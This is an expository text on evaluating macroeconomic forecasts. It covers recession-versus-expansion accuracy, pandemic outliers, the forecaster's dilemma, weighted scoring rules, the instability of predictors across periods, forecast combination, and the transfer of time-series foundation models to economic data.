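*Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates* reports that simple forecasts built from components of GDP, such as consumer spending, beat the AR(2) at horizons of one to three quarters. The gains were clearest in recessions and modest in expansions. These equations are small, so noise in the many coefficients of larger models is a likely reason for their weak record in expansions.

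### The same comparison for 216 series

GDP is only one series, and 1992–2011 contains only two recessions. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability*, extended the comparison to 216 quarterly US series, with data from 1960 to 2018. They compared an AR(4) benchmark with a model that added five common factors, extracted from about 100 of the series. They fitted both models on an expanding window that first ended in 1984, and scored forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead for 1985 to mid-2018.

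They sorted the forecasts by NBER's recession dates. For forecasts h quarters ahead, they extended each recession by h − 1 quarters, because growth over four quarters stays low for some time after a recession ends. The table shows how often the factor model beat the AR(4), with the median relative RMSFE in brackets.

| Quarters ahead | Whole period | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% (1.000) | 38.9% (1.009) | 62.0% (0.953) |
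| 2 | 45.8% (1.006) | 25.0% (1.038) | 63.0% (0.943) |
| 4 | 47.7% (1.006) | 24.5% (1.065) | 69.4% (0.913) |

Over the full period, the factor model and the benchmark appear about equally accurate. But the factor model was more accurate for 62–69% of the series in recessions and only 25–39% in expansions. The full-period ratio understated the model's relative accuracy in recessions for 67–81% of the series, depending on the horizon. The factor model beat the benchmark only in recessions for about 45% of the series, in both recessions and expansions for about 20%, and in neither for about 30%.

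The overall MSFE ratio is an average of the ratios in each regime, weighted by each regime's share of the benchmark's squared error. The table shows this for some well-known series. Its last column is the recession share, which follows from the other three columns.

| Series and horizon | Whole period | Expansions | Recessions | Recessions' share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | 1.018 | 1.166 | 0.768 | 42% |
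| GDP, 4 quarters | 0.911 | 1.230 | 0.756 | 73% |
| Hours worked, 4 quarters | 0.891 | 1.201 | 0.747 | 73% |
| Unemployment rate, 1 quarter | 0.837 | 0.964 | 0.507 | 34% |

Four quarters ahead, the factor model's GDP forecasts look about 9% better than the benchmark's overall, but they were 23% worse in most quarters and 24% better in about a sixth of them. One quarter ahead, the model looks slightly worse than the benchmark overall, although its root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) was 23% lower in recessions.

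The researchers also compared squared errors quarter by quarter. In expansions, the median difference across the 216 series was close to zero, and it was especially steady late in the long expansions of the 1990s and 2010s. In recessions, it was usually positive, meaning the factor model was more accurate. For more than three-quarters of the series, the model that was more accurate in recessions was also more accurate over the whole period.

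The better estimation method also depended on the regime. For longer horizons, Siliverstovs and Wochner tried an estimator that allows for the correlation between overlapping targets. Compared with ordinary least squares, it improved the factor model's forecasts for most series in expansions but tended to worsen them in recessions. Over the whole period, it did better for only about a third of the series.

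They report that the main pattern holds with a rolling window, other benchmarks and other ways of dating the recessions. But it rests on three recessions, which contain roughly a dozen of the 134 scored quarters, and many of the 216 series fell together in each. The researchers tested the forecasts on revised data and replaced extreme values, including some in the targets, which probably removed a few of the largest errors. Their significance tests measure whether the factors contain useful information, not whether the forecasts were better. For consumer prices in expansions, the factor model had a slightly higher RMSFE than the benchmark, yet the one-quarter-ahead test was significant in the model's favor at the 10% level.

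### Newer models gain and lose in particular episodes

The foundation model MACROCAST shows a similar pattern in monthly data. Carriero and colleagues plotted the ratio of its RMSFE to that of an AR(1) over each trailing 12 months, for five series and several horizons. The ratio crossed 1 repeatedly for every series. MACROCAST was much more accurate than the AR(1) on employment, the unemployment rate and the federal funds rate in the 2008–09 crisis, and its relative accuracy also improved around the 2001 recession. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the mid-2000s and in 2016–19. The ratios for industrial production and capacity utilisation stayed close to 1 throughout.

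Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel (2026), in *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions*, tested 11 structural models and two Bayesian vector autoregressions on the US and the euro area, and found that no model was best everywhere. Small models did well in stable periods and at short horizons. Structural models that included lending frictions, more flexible inflation targets or a detailed labour market improved forecasts in recessions. The vector autoregressions forecast interest rates well, especially in expansions. Adding special pandemic shocks helped only temporarily.

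Economists had models with lending frictions before 2008, but forecasters adopted them widely only after the crisis showed that these frictions mattered. Testing such a model on 2007–09 therefore tests a design chosen partly with hindsight, even if every coefficient comes from earlier data. The same hindsight applies to the special pandemic shocks added to models for 2020.

### The pandemic in training data and in scores

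In the spring of 2020, outcomes were far outside the range of the test periods. US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall in the data that forecasters normally use. GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.7% in the second quarter. According to Siliverstovs, the New York Fed's nowcasts in early March did not indicate a severe recession. They fell steeply from mid-April, and during May they came close to the figure BEA published later. A forecaster who used the average of past growth would have missed by about 34 percentage points.

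A model with an RMSFE of 2 points over the 140 quarters before 2020 would have seemed very unlikely to miss by even 8 points. Its squared errors over those quarters add up to 560. A single error of 34 points adds 1,156 and raises the RMSFE to 3.5. Any ranking of models that includes that quarter depends mostly on it. *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements*, which studies euro area GDP, argues that forecasters cannot quietly ignore errors of this size and should be open about how much such errors affect the usual measures. An easy way to show the effect is to report scores with and without those quarters.

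The same quarters also distort the training data. Suppose a researcher fits an AR(1) to 100 quarters of growth with an average of 2.5%, a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a coefficient of 0.3 on the previous quarter. Growth in 2020 was roughly −5%, −32%, 33% and 4%. Adding those four quarters changes the coefficient to −0.2, because the huge fall was followed immediately by a huge rebound. After an ordinary recession quarter with growth of −6%, the old equation forecasts about zero growth, and the new one forecasts more than 4%.

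With an expanding window, the coefficient would take about 400 ordinary quarters to become positive again. With a ten-year rolling window, it would stay distorted until 2030 and then jump as the distortion disappeared over a few quarters, although nothing in the economy had changed at that point.

The simplest fix is to leave the extreme months out of the estimation. Schorfheide and Song suggested this for March to June 2020, and found that forecasts made after the extreme months were about as good as those made before the pandemic. Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, agree that this may be acceptable for estimating coefficients, but not for forecasting, because it can understate uncertainty. They model the pandemic as a jump in the size of all shocks at once, which then fades. In estimation, a month whose shocks are s times their usual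 size gets a weight of 1/s². With s = 10, the quarters of 2020 in the AR(1) example would count a hundredth as much as the others, and the coefficient would be 0.28.

Weighting the months of spring 2020 instead of dropping them changes the coefficients little, but including their estimated volatility changes the forecast intervals a lot. A forecaster who dropped those months would have based intervals for the second half of the year on the calm years of 2010–19. Under Lenza and Primiceri's method, the intervals widen in the spring and narrow as the estimated volatility fades.

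Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* treats dropping the pandemic months as the extreme case of discounting them. The method gives each pandemic month its own dummy variable and uses a prior to set how much of that month's movement the dummy absorbs. If the dummy absorbs everything, the month has no influence on the other coefficients, just as if the researcher had dropped it. In an empirical exercise, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the pandemic's information.

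Using these methods in a rolling test can give the forecaster knowledge that was not available at the time. Lenza and Primiceri's working paper came out in August 2020, so a test that applies the method at an April 2020 origin uses a tool that had not yet been published. Nobody knew in April how long the extreme months would last, either. A fairer test applies a general rule for outliers at every origin, including those before 2020, or switches to the new method only at origins after its publication.

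Dropping the months from the scores, as Carriero and colleagues did, is a separate decision that does not change the coefficients.

### The inflation surge was a different kind of shock

From 1992 to 2019, US 12-month consumer price inflation stayed between about −2% and 5.6%, so a forecaster who always expected 2% would never have been wrong by much more than 4 points. In June 2022 inflation reached 9.1%, and the same forecast would have missed by about 7 points. A rolling test scored on 1992–2019 would have included two recessions but no inflation surge.

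Good results in earlier recessions did not predict later results well either. MACROCAST forecast the federal funds rate better than the AR(1) when the Federal Reserve cut rates in 2008–09, but much worse when the Fed raised them in 2022–23. The rate rose steadily then, and the AR(1), which forecasts roughly the last value, tracked it well. MACROCAST also did worse than the AR(1) on unemployment in 2022–24. Its 25-year average ratio for the funds rate is still favourable, at 0.863 one month ahead, because of its gains in 2008–09.

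Some newer models appear to have done better on the 2021 inflation surge. Carriero and colleagues cite BISTRO, a model from the Bank for International Settlements, which correctly forecast that the rise would persist. They also note that leakage can't be ruled out for such models, and a surge that dominates two years of data is one of the easier things for a model to have learned in training.

### Scoring only the bad quarters rewards gloom

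After missing a crisis, forecasters want to know which model would have predicted it, so they rank models on crisis dates alone. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that such a ranking can put a very bad forecaster first. In their simulation, the outcome is the sum of a knowable signal with variance 1/3 and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the signal and forecasts it. Another always forecasts the long-run average of zero. The third, an extremist, knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it.

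| Forecaster | MSFE, all outcomes | MSFE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Signal plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is about ten times worse over all outcomes than the honest forecaster, who reports the signal, but is best on the highest outcomes. An outcome of 2 usually needs both a high signal and noise that pushes the outcome up, and the signal accounts for only a third of it on average, or 0.67. On those dates, the honest forecast is therefore too low by 1.33 on average, and the extremist's is too high by 1.17. Choosing dates by their high outcomes tends to select cases where noise that nobody could have predicted raised the outcome above the honest forecast.

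The effect is strongest where little is predictable, as with most macroeconomic series at long horizons. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive for forecasters who are judged only after disasters to exaggerate the probability of disaster, since nobody checks their forecasts in years without one. The paper argues that even sorting forecasts into groups by outcome biases the evaluation.

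Scoring by NBER recession is a selection of this kind, because the committee identifies recessions from falls in activity. The results of Chauvet and Potter, and of Siliverstovs and Wochner, therefore need rechecking. Suppose growth averages 3% in expansion quarters and −3% in recession quarters, with a variance of 4 around each average. One quarter in ten is in recession, and nobody can tell which in advance. The best possible forecast is then 2.4% every quarter. A pessimistic forecaster with no extra information always predicts 1.4%. The table compares that forecaster's relative RMSFE with the factor model's for GDP.

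| | Expansions | Recessions | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy forecaster against the best forecast | 1.23 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Factor model against AR(4), 1 quarter ahead | 1.17 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Factor model against AR(4), 4 quarters ahead | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Lowering every benchmark forecast by the same amount would produce a pattern much like the factor model's at one quarter, so the 23% gain in recessions is not by itself evidence of skill. The four-quarter result is stronger evidence because the factor model was also more accurate over all quarters combined. A constant reduction cannot achieve that against an unbiased benchmark. If the benchmark was too optimistic on average, correcting it is a real improvement. The nowcasting evidence is stronger still, because those models gained greatly in recessions without losing much in expansions.

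Siliverstovs and Wochner argue that recessions distort the full-period average and make it misleading. Lerch and colleagues say that using all the dates is arguably the only remedy. The two positions are compatible if the researcher uses the split between recessions and calm years to describe where the overall score came from, always reports both parts, and chooses between models by their full-period scores or by something known in advance, not by their recession scores alone.

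Dropping extreme dates causes the opposite bias. A test that leaves out the spring of 2020 favours a forecaster who gives such events no chance, because that forecaster is slightly more accurate on the other dates.

### Sorting by what forecasters knew at the time

A researcher can safely sort forecasts by their predicted values. If the forecasts are reliable, growth should average −1% over all the dates on which the forecast was −1%. Sorting by outcome has no such standard, because even a forecaster who uses the available information perfectly will, on average, forecast too high on the dates with the lowest outcomes.

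The researcher can also sort by an economic variable observed at the origin. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, built a test for this. If d(t+h) is the difference between two methods' losses and S(t) is an indicator such as recent GDP growth, they estimate

d(t+h) = μ + θ·[S(t) ≥ γ] + error

where the bracket equals 1 when the indicator is at or above the threshold γ and 0 otherwise. The average difference is μ on one side of the threshold and μ + θ on the other. The null hypothesis is that both are zero, so that the methods are equally accurate in every state. Earlier researchers often picked γ after looking at the results. Here the test estimates γ and uses stricter critical values to allow for the search. Other versions let the change happen gradually, or respond to large deviations in either direction.

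Odendahl and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of the US equity premium for 1966–2011. Forecasts based on the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, were no better on average than the mean of past premiums, but they were significantly better when GDP growth was low. Giacomini and White's test and the fluctuation test did not detect this. For industrial production from 1971 to 2019, forecasts based on job vacancies and new orders for durable goods were better than those from an autoregression when financial conditions were tight.

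Both state variables have a weakness as real-time signals. The monthly GDP series comes from a method published in 2020, so no forecaster had it in the 1970s, and the Chicago Fed revises past values of its financial conditions index as new data arrive. The simulations suggest that the test still works when the state is measured with error, but a forecaster who wants to act on the result would still need to check it with the data vintages available at each forecast origin.

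Switching models on a signal also helps only if the signal is accurate enough. In the earlier example, model A has an MSFE of 1.0 in expansions and 4.0 in recessions, and model B has 0.9 and 9.0. Suppose 8% of months are in recession, and an indicator flags 60% of recession months and wrongly flags 5% of the others. When it flags a month, the chance of recession is about 51%, and A is the better choice, with an expected squared error of 2.5 against 5.0 for B.

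When the indicator does not signal a recession, however, A still has the lower error, 1.11 against 1.19, because 3.5% of those months are in recession and B loses its small advantage once that share passes 2%. With the same rate of false alarms, the indicator would have to catch about 78% of recession months before a forecaster should use B in the months without a signal. A table that splits the errors by NBER dates greatly overstates the gain from switching between A and B.

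The economic states that affected accuracy in the past also have to recur. Odendahl and colleagues mention a finding by Stock and Watson that forecasts of inflation from unemployment improved when unemployment was more than 1.5 points from its normal level. Unemployment was about 3.6% in mid-2022, within a point or so of most estimates of normal, so that rule would not have flagged the largest inflation forecast errors in decades.

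### Scores that emphasise bad outcomes

The other repair needs probability forecasts. A score is proper if forecasters expect the best result when they report the probabilities they believe. Suppose the true chance of a fall in GDP is 10%, and the score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a fall, 0 for no fall), so lower is better. An honest forecaster who says 10% expects 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. An alarmist who always says 60% expects 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.34. If a researcher scores only the quarters with a fall, the alarmist does better, with 0.16 against the honest forecaster's 0.81.

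The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up this squared gap over every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − [y ≤ z])² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below z, and the bracket equals 1 if it was. Lower scores are better. To emphasise bad outcomes, the researcher multiplies the squared gap by a weight w(z) that is large for low values of z and small or zero elsewhere. The forecast's statements about severe falls then count most, but every date still enters the test, including those on which nothing bad happened.

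Weighting each date's score by a function w(y) of its outcome y makes the score improper. If g is the true density, the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)·g(y), so a forecaster has an incentive to shift probability towards the outcomes that the researcher weights most heavily.

Lerch and colleagues compared four models' forecasts of US GDP growth from 1985 to mid-2011, using data as published at the time. One group of these models lets coefficients and volatility drift over time. The table shows average scores for forecasts four quarters ahead.

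| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, quarters with growth below 0.1% | Weighted CRPS, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.359 | 0.870 | 0.068 |
| Autoregression, drifting | 0.329 | 0.970 | 0.062 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.402 | 0.924 | 0.062 |
| Vector autoregression, drifting | 0.420 | 0.978 | 0.080 |

The drifting autoregression is best over all quarters but second worst in the weakest tenth. Under the weighted score, it ties for first with the plain vector autoregression. Selecting quarters by outcome also gave an absurd result for inflation. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed better at forecasting four quarters ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

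Weighted scores do not add evidence. In simulations with 100 observations, they were not consistently better than ordinary scores at distinguishing better forecasts from worse ones. When the threshold is so extreme that no outcome in the sample lies beyond it, the weighted score depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to the region beyond it, and a lower probability gets a better score. If the true distribution has a heavy tail, the score then tends to rank the worse forecaster higher. A test on the expansion from July 2009 to February 2020, with a weight on severe recessions, would have favored whichever model gave a severe recession the lowest probability.

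### Adding regimes that the record lacks

Bank regulators require a bad period by rule. Under the international market-risk standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank that uses its own model has to calculate its potential losses as if a past crisis were under way. The bank searches back to at least 2007 for the 12 months in which its current portfolio would have lost most. The measure is expected shortfall, or ES, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Because some risk factors have short histories, the bank calculates

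ES = ES(reduced, stress) × max[1, ES(full, current)/ES(reduced, current)]

The reduced set contains only factors with data for the stress period, and the ratio scales up its result to account for the missing factors. If the reduced set gives 100 in the stress period and 40 today, and the full set gives 44 today, the requirement is based on 100 × 44/40 = 110.

The rule prevents a long calm period from making a portfolio look safe, but it can use only the crises in the record. Before 2022, the years since 2007 contained no rapid rise in US policy rates, so there was no suitable stress period for a portfolio exposed to one.

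A macroeconomic forecaster can apply the idea by keeping the 18 recession months of 2008–09 in every later training window. This gives a model data on how a recession behaves but makes its forecasts less accurate in ordinary months. If growth is 3% in expansion and −3% in recession, a ten-year window from the 2010s has a mean of 3%, and adding the 18 months lowers it to 2.2%. The added months are more useful for estimating how large errors can get than for the central forecast. They also don't add a recession to the test, because a model trained on 2008 cannot be scored fairly on 2008.

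Other countries offer more recessions to score. Čapek and colleagues use the euro area alongside the US, and an earlier study by Siliverstovs compared stock-return forecasts across booms and busts in ten industrial countries. The additional evidence is smaller than it looks, because many countries were in recession together in 2008–09 and again in 2020. If the loss differences in N countries have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

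N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ten countries and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.4. Recessions that hit one country alone add more, such as a banking crisis in a small economy, but a model that handles one may not suit the United States.

Simulated data can contain as many crises as the researcher wants. MACROCAST's artificial series include switches between calm and volatile regimes, and the resampled blocks of real data in its training last two to eight years, long enough to preserve how recessions unfold. But these blocks contain only events that had already happened, so no block drawn from data up to February 2020 includes anything like the fall in payrolls that April. The developers also clip the most extreme values.

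A researcher can invent a larger shock and score each method on it. The scores then depend on assumptions about how long the shock lasts, which series move together and whether the economy rebounds. In the AR(1) example, the quick rebound of 2020 turned the coefficient negative. If growth had stayed low for a year, the coefficient would have implied that deep falls persist, and the equation's forecasts for the next recession would have been too low instead of too high.

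## Whether a good record carries over to later years and other variables

A forecaster who chooses a model for its record assumes that whatever made the model accurate will last. Recessions are one reason it may not, but models also lose their accuracy from one long period to the next, even when both periods contain booms and recessions. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, measured how often this happens.

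### From one period to the next

They used quarterly data for 1959–99 from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with up to 43 series per country. Most of the series are asset prices in a broad sense, such as interest rates, share prices, exchange rates and the price of gold. The rest measure economic activity, wages, goods prices and money.

Stock and Watson regressed each target on its own recent values and those of one predictor at a time. They used an expanding window and chose the number of lags again at every forecast origin. The benchmark was an autoregression, which is the same regression without the predictor. They scored the forecasts for 1971–84 and 1985–99 separately, and the table shows how often a predictor beat the benchmark. Each row covers 541 combinations of country, predictor and target.

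| Target | Quarters ahead | Beat it in 1971–84 | Beat it in 1985–99 | Beat it in both | Expected in both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 31% | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| Inflation | 4 | 35% | 27% | 11% | 10% |
| Inflation | 8 | 37% | 30% | 13% | 11% |
| Output | 2 | 28% | 39% | 12% | 11% |
| Output | 4 | 33% | 36% | 13% | 12% |
| Output | 8 | 38% | 33% | 15% | 12% |

Predictors that improved four-quarter inflation forecasts in the first period, which lasted fourteen years, were only about six percentage points more likely than the others to do so in the second. About 31% of them succeeded again, compared with about 25% of those that had failed.

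Asset prices did even worse as predictors of inflation. Only 24% of those that succeeded in the first period also succeeded later, compared with 39% of those that had failed in the first period.

The best-known case is the term spread as a predictor of US GDP growth four quarters ahead. Its RMSFE relative to a simple autoregression was 0.69 in the first period and 1.58 in the second. (Stock and Watson publish ratios of MSFEs, and these figures are their square roots.) The autoregression's RMSFE fell from 3.19 percentage points to 1.31, so the term-spread model's RMSFE was about 2.2 points in the first period and 2.1 in the second. A researcher who checked only the size of the model's own errors would have called it stable. But the economy had become much less volatile, and the autoregression's forecasts became more accurate as a result, while the term-spread model's barely improved.

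Even the choice between two simple benchmarks did not carry over to the later period. A rule that forecasts US inflation over the next four quarters to equal inflation over the last four had an RMSFE 1.09 times the autoregression's in 1971–84 and 0.89 times in 1985–99.

Reversals like these could be due to chance, because each period contains only about 60 overlapping forecasts. To check, Stock and Watson simulated a world in which the relations never change. They

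1. fitted a two-variable autoregression to each of the 788 pairs of target and predictor that had complete data;
2. drew one of these fitted models at random and generated an artificial history from it, as long as the real one;
3. ran the same forecasting test on the artificial data and recorded how much the ratio of MSFEs changed between the two periods;
4. did this for 5,000 artificial pairs.

| Change in the MSFE ratio between periods | Real data | Simulated stable relations |
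|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Range of the middle 50% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Range of the middle 80% | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Chance alone produces a spread about a third as wide as the actual spread at the quartiles, and about a quarter as wide further out. Chance explains less of the spread than these fractions suggest, because the variances of independent sources add, not their widths. If the changes were normally distributed, removing the effect of chance would narrow the interquartile range only from 0.34 to about 0.32.

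The simulated shocks had a constant variance, but many real series became less volatile in the 1980s, so some of the excess may come from this rather than from changes in the relations between variables. A separate test of the coefficients does suggest that many relations changed, since it rejected stability for 77% of the inflation equations and 66% of the output equations.

Statistical significance in the full sample did not help identify the durable predictors. By the standard test, 40% of the predictors added significant information about inflation, but only 9% beat the benchmark in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead. Predictors that passed the test were no more likely than the others to have stable coefficients.

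### Do later studies agree?

Similarly, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov's 2024 update, described earlier, found that most of the recently proposed predictors of the equity premium had already lost significance or forecast poorly. MACROCAST's advantage over an AR(1) reversed repeatedly between 1999 and 2024 in all five macroeconomic series that Carriero and colleagues plotted.

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) shows a similar reversal over a much shorter time in New Zealand. It forecasts annual growth in GDP and three groups of industries one quarter ahead, ranks nine models by RMSFE on each series, and averages the ranks. In 2017–19 an automatically chosen ARIMA model had an average rank of 4.25, against 7.25 for a forecast of no change. In 2023–24 the ARIMA model's average rank was 7.75, against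 4.25 for no change. A forecaster who had picked the better of these two in 2019 would have picked the worse one for 2023, but this is weak evidence because the later period has only seven quarters.

These studies follow a few models closely, while Stock and Watson counted successes across hundreds of predictors. The studies therefore support the general finding but not the exact percentages. Models with many inputs may also perform more consistently than single predictors, as averages of forecasts did in Stock and Watson's data.

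### Combining forecasts

Stock and Watson avoided choosing a single predictor by averaging the forecasts from all the individual predictors, after dropping the highest and the lowest. The table shows how often this combination beat the autoregression across all countries, both periods and the three horizons.

| Target | Cases in which the combination won | Worst relative RMSFE |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 41 of 42 | 1.00 |
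| GDP deflator (the price index for all output) | 35 of 39 | 1.02 |
| Real GDP | 32 of 39 | 1.02 |
| Industrial production | 42 of 42 | 0.99 |

The combination's gains were moderate. Its relative RMSFE for US consumer prices four quarters ahead was 0.92 in the first period and 0.94 in the second. For US GDP it was 0.91 and then 1.00, so the combination gained nothing after 1985, but it still did better than the term spread, whose relative RMSFE rose to 1.58.

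It seems odd that forecasts which usually lose to an autoregression should beat it when averaged. Suppose the unpredictable part of the target has variance σ², each of N forecasts adds a mistake with variance v, and the mistakes average zero and have correlation ρ with one another. Then

MSFE of the average = σ² + v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With σ² = 1, v = 0.3 and N = 20, each forecast has an MSFE of 1.30. If ρ is 0.2, their average has an MSFE of 1.07, so an autoregression with an MSFE of 1.15 would be more accurate than each of the 20 forecasts but less accurate than their average. If ρ is 0.8, the average has an MSFE of 1.24, and the autoregression is more accurate.

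Combining forecasts works if the predictors fail at different times and in different directions, and Stock and Watson's results fit this. When they added the same variable to every model (the term spread when forecasting output, and the gap between industrial production and its trend when forecasting inflation), the combinations still usually beat the benchmark, but by smaller margins and less reliably. Stock and Watson suggest that the shared variable made all the models go wrong together.

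Stock and Watson point out that weighted averages favouring forecasts that have been more accurate often do worse than a simple mean or median, although in theory they should do better. This makes sense if past accuracy is a poor predictor of future accuracy, because the weights are then mostly noise.

One reason to discount these results slightly is that Stock and Watson chose their predictors largely because earlier research had found them useful, and some of that research covered the test years. A forecaster in 1971 would have chosen a somewhat different set of predictors.

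Combining also worked better for some kinds of predictor than for others. For US consumer prices four quarters ahead, combining only activity measures, such as unemployment and capacity utilisation, gave a relative RMSFE of 0.85 in the first period and 0.91 in the second. For inflation, activity measures were the only group that usually improved on the autoregression. For output, combinations of asset prices alone often did better than combinations of all the predictors.

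### One model, many targets

A good record on one variable can also fail to carry over to another. Siliverstovs and Wochner forecast 216 US series with the same factor model and AR(4) benchmark. They sorted the database's 14 subject groups into four categories by how often the factor model beat the benchmark.

| Factor model's performance | Groups (number of series) |
|---|---|
| Good | National accounts (22), industrial production (15), employment and unemployment (44), inventories, orders and sales (6), business balance sheets (11) |
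| Good to moderate | Earnings and productivity (10), interest rates (18), money and credit (14), consumer sentiment (1) |
| Moderate to poor | Housing (11), prices (46), household balance sheets (9), share prices (5) |
| Poor | Exchange rates (4) |

The factor model did well on series that measure real activity and badly on most prices. Results varied little within each group, so the type of variable is a useful guide to how the model will do. Four quarters ahead, the model's relative RMSFE over the whole period was 0.84 for imports, 0.88 for private investment and 0.95 for consumption, but 1.04 for exports and 1.19 for consumer prices.

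For about half of the price series, the factor model was as accurate as the benchmark most of the time but did worse overall because of a few very large misses. For about 10%, it had a small but steady disadvantage, and for about 20%, it had both the steady disadvantage and the large misses. A researcher who tested the model on prices over a short period without one of the large misses could have concluded that it was no less accurate than the benchmark.

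### Why success on one target need not transfer

An autoregression already captures the part of a series that its own past explains. For a series with coefficient φ on its previous value, that part is φ^(2h) of the variance at horizon h. Four quarters ahead, it is 43% if φ is 0.9 and almost nothing if φ is 0.3. Extra predictors can help only with the rest, which in some series is unpredictable.

Suppose the extra predictors can explain a share g of the benchmark's squared error, and the model needs k extra coefficients, estimated from n quarters. Then

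relative RMSFE ≈ √[(1 − g)(1 + k/n)]

With five extra coefficients and 100 quarters of data, roughly the factor model's situation at its first forecast, the predictors must explain about 5% of the benchmark's error for the model to match the benchmark. If they explain 10% for one target variable, the relative RMSFE is 0.97. If they explain 2% for another, it is 1.01. The predictors are informative about both variables, but the model is more accurate than the benchmark only for the first.

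A method with a good record on a series that is never revised may do much worse on one that is, especially if the revised series is persistent. Statistical agencies revise GDP heavily, but Stock and Watson note that they do not revise consumer price indices in the same way. An error of variance r² in the latest published figure adds φ²r² to the expected squared error of a one-quarter forecast from an autoregression. With r = 1, that is 0.09 for a series with φ = 0.3 and 0.81 for one with φ = 0.9.

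**Policy.** A central bank that reacts to a predictor can remove its predictive power. Suppose inflation next year is

π = a·x − b·i + ε

where x is the predictor, i is the interest rate and ε is unpredictable. If the central bank sets i = c·x, then

π = (a − b·c)·x + ε

If c equals a/b, a regression of inflation on x gives a coefficient of zero, even though x still pushes inflation up and the bank still offsets the effect. Stock and Watson make a similar point about inflation targeting, and add that such a change would not generally make output unpredictable. Their US results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The share of predictors that beat the benchmark four quarters ahead fell from 38% before 1985 to 17% afterwards for inflation, but rose from 33% to 35% for output.

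Different variables respond to different shocks. The factor model draws on US series, which probably cover demand in the United States better than demand abroad. That would explain why it forecast imports well and exports no better than the benchmark. Patterns in share prices and exchange rates tend to disappear once investors discover them and trade on them.

Success on several targets can look like more evidence than it is when the targets move together. GDP includes consumption and investment, and hours worked rise and fall with output. Forecasting all four well in one recession is therefore closer to one success than to four independent ones.

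### Do pretrained models transfer?

Time-series foundation models ought to have an advantage here, because their training data already include many kinds of series. The study of New Zealand gives the most favourable evidence. It tests three families of pretrained models on national GDP and the three groups of industries. Salesforce's Moirai was far more accurate than the rest. For services, the base version's RMSFE over the full sample was 1.18 points, against 2.39 for the ARIMA model. For goods-producing industries, it was 1.57 against 4.63.

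Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also compared Moirai with two models used by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which draw on many economic indicators. For quarterly GDP growth between early 2009 and early 2019, Moirai's RMSFE was 0.27, against 0.49 and 0.63 for the bank's models. The researchers call the three comparable because they did not find the differences significant. However, their reported tests compare each model with an ARIMA model, so the results don't show whether Moirai was significantly more accurate than the bank's models.

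These results are more likely due to a fault in the test than to skill. In 2020–22, the ARIMA model's RMSFE for goods-producing industries was 10.98 points and Moirai's was 3.78. Moirai received only the past values of the series, which could not have shown that the government was about to close most workplaces. The researchers acknowledge that the test series may have leaked into the models' training data. The two other families, Chronos and TimeGPT, showed no significant gain over the ARIMA model for national GDP at the 5% level.

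The comparison by Carriero and colleagues on the US monthly database is more informative because it covers 123 series and uses data as published at the time. For each category of series, the table gives the median RMSFE relative to an AR(1) at a 12-month horizon. Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small are general models used as released, and MACROCAST is the small model retrained for each date.

| Category | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai2-Small | MACROCAST |
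|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Labour market | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Consumption and inventories | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Housing | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Money and credit | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Prices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share prices | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

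The general models are much better than the benchmark on housing and about the same or slightly worse on almost everything else. A developer who tested one only on housing would greatly overestimate how well it forecasts output or prices. Even the housing result may partly reflect a weak benchmark. Carriero and colleagues suggest that an AR(1) is poor at capturing how housing starts and permits return to normal over a year or so, and an autoregression with more lags might have done better. They also can't rule out that the larger models' training data helped.

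A good record carries over a little more at shorter horizons. One month ahead, all the models beat the AR(1) on the typical labour-market series, the three pretrained ones by 4% to 7%. On the typical price series, Chronos-2 and MACROCAST beat it by about 4% to 5%, but the gain on prices had almost disappeared by three months ahead.

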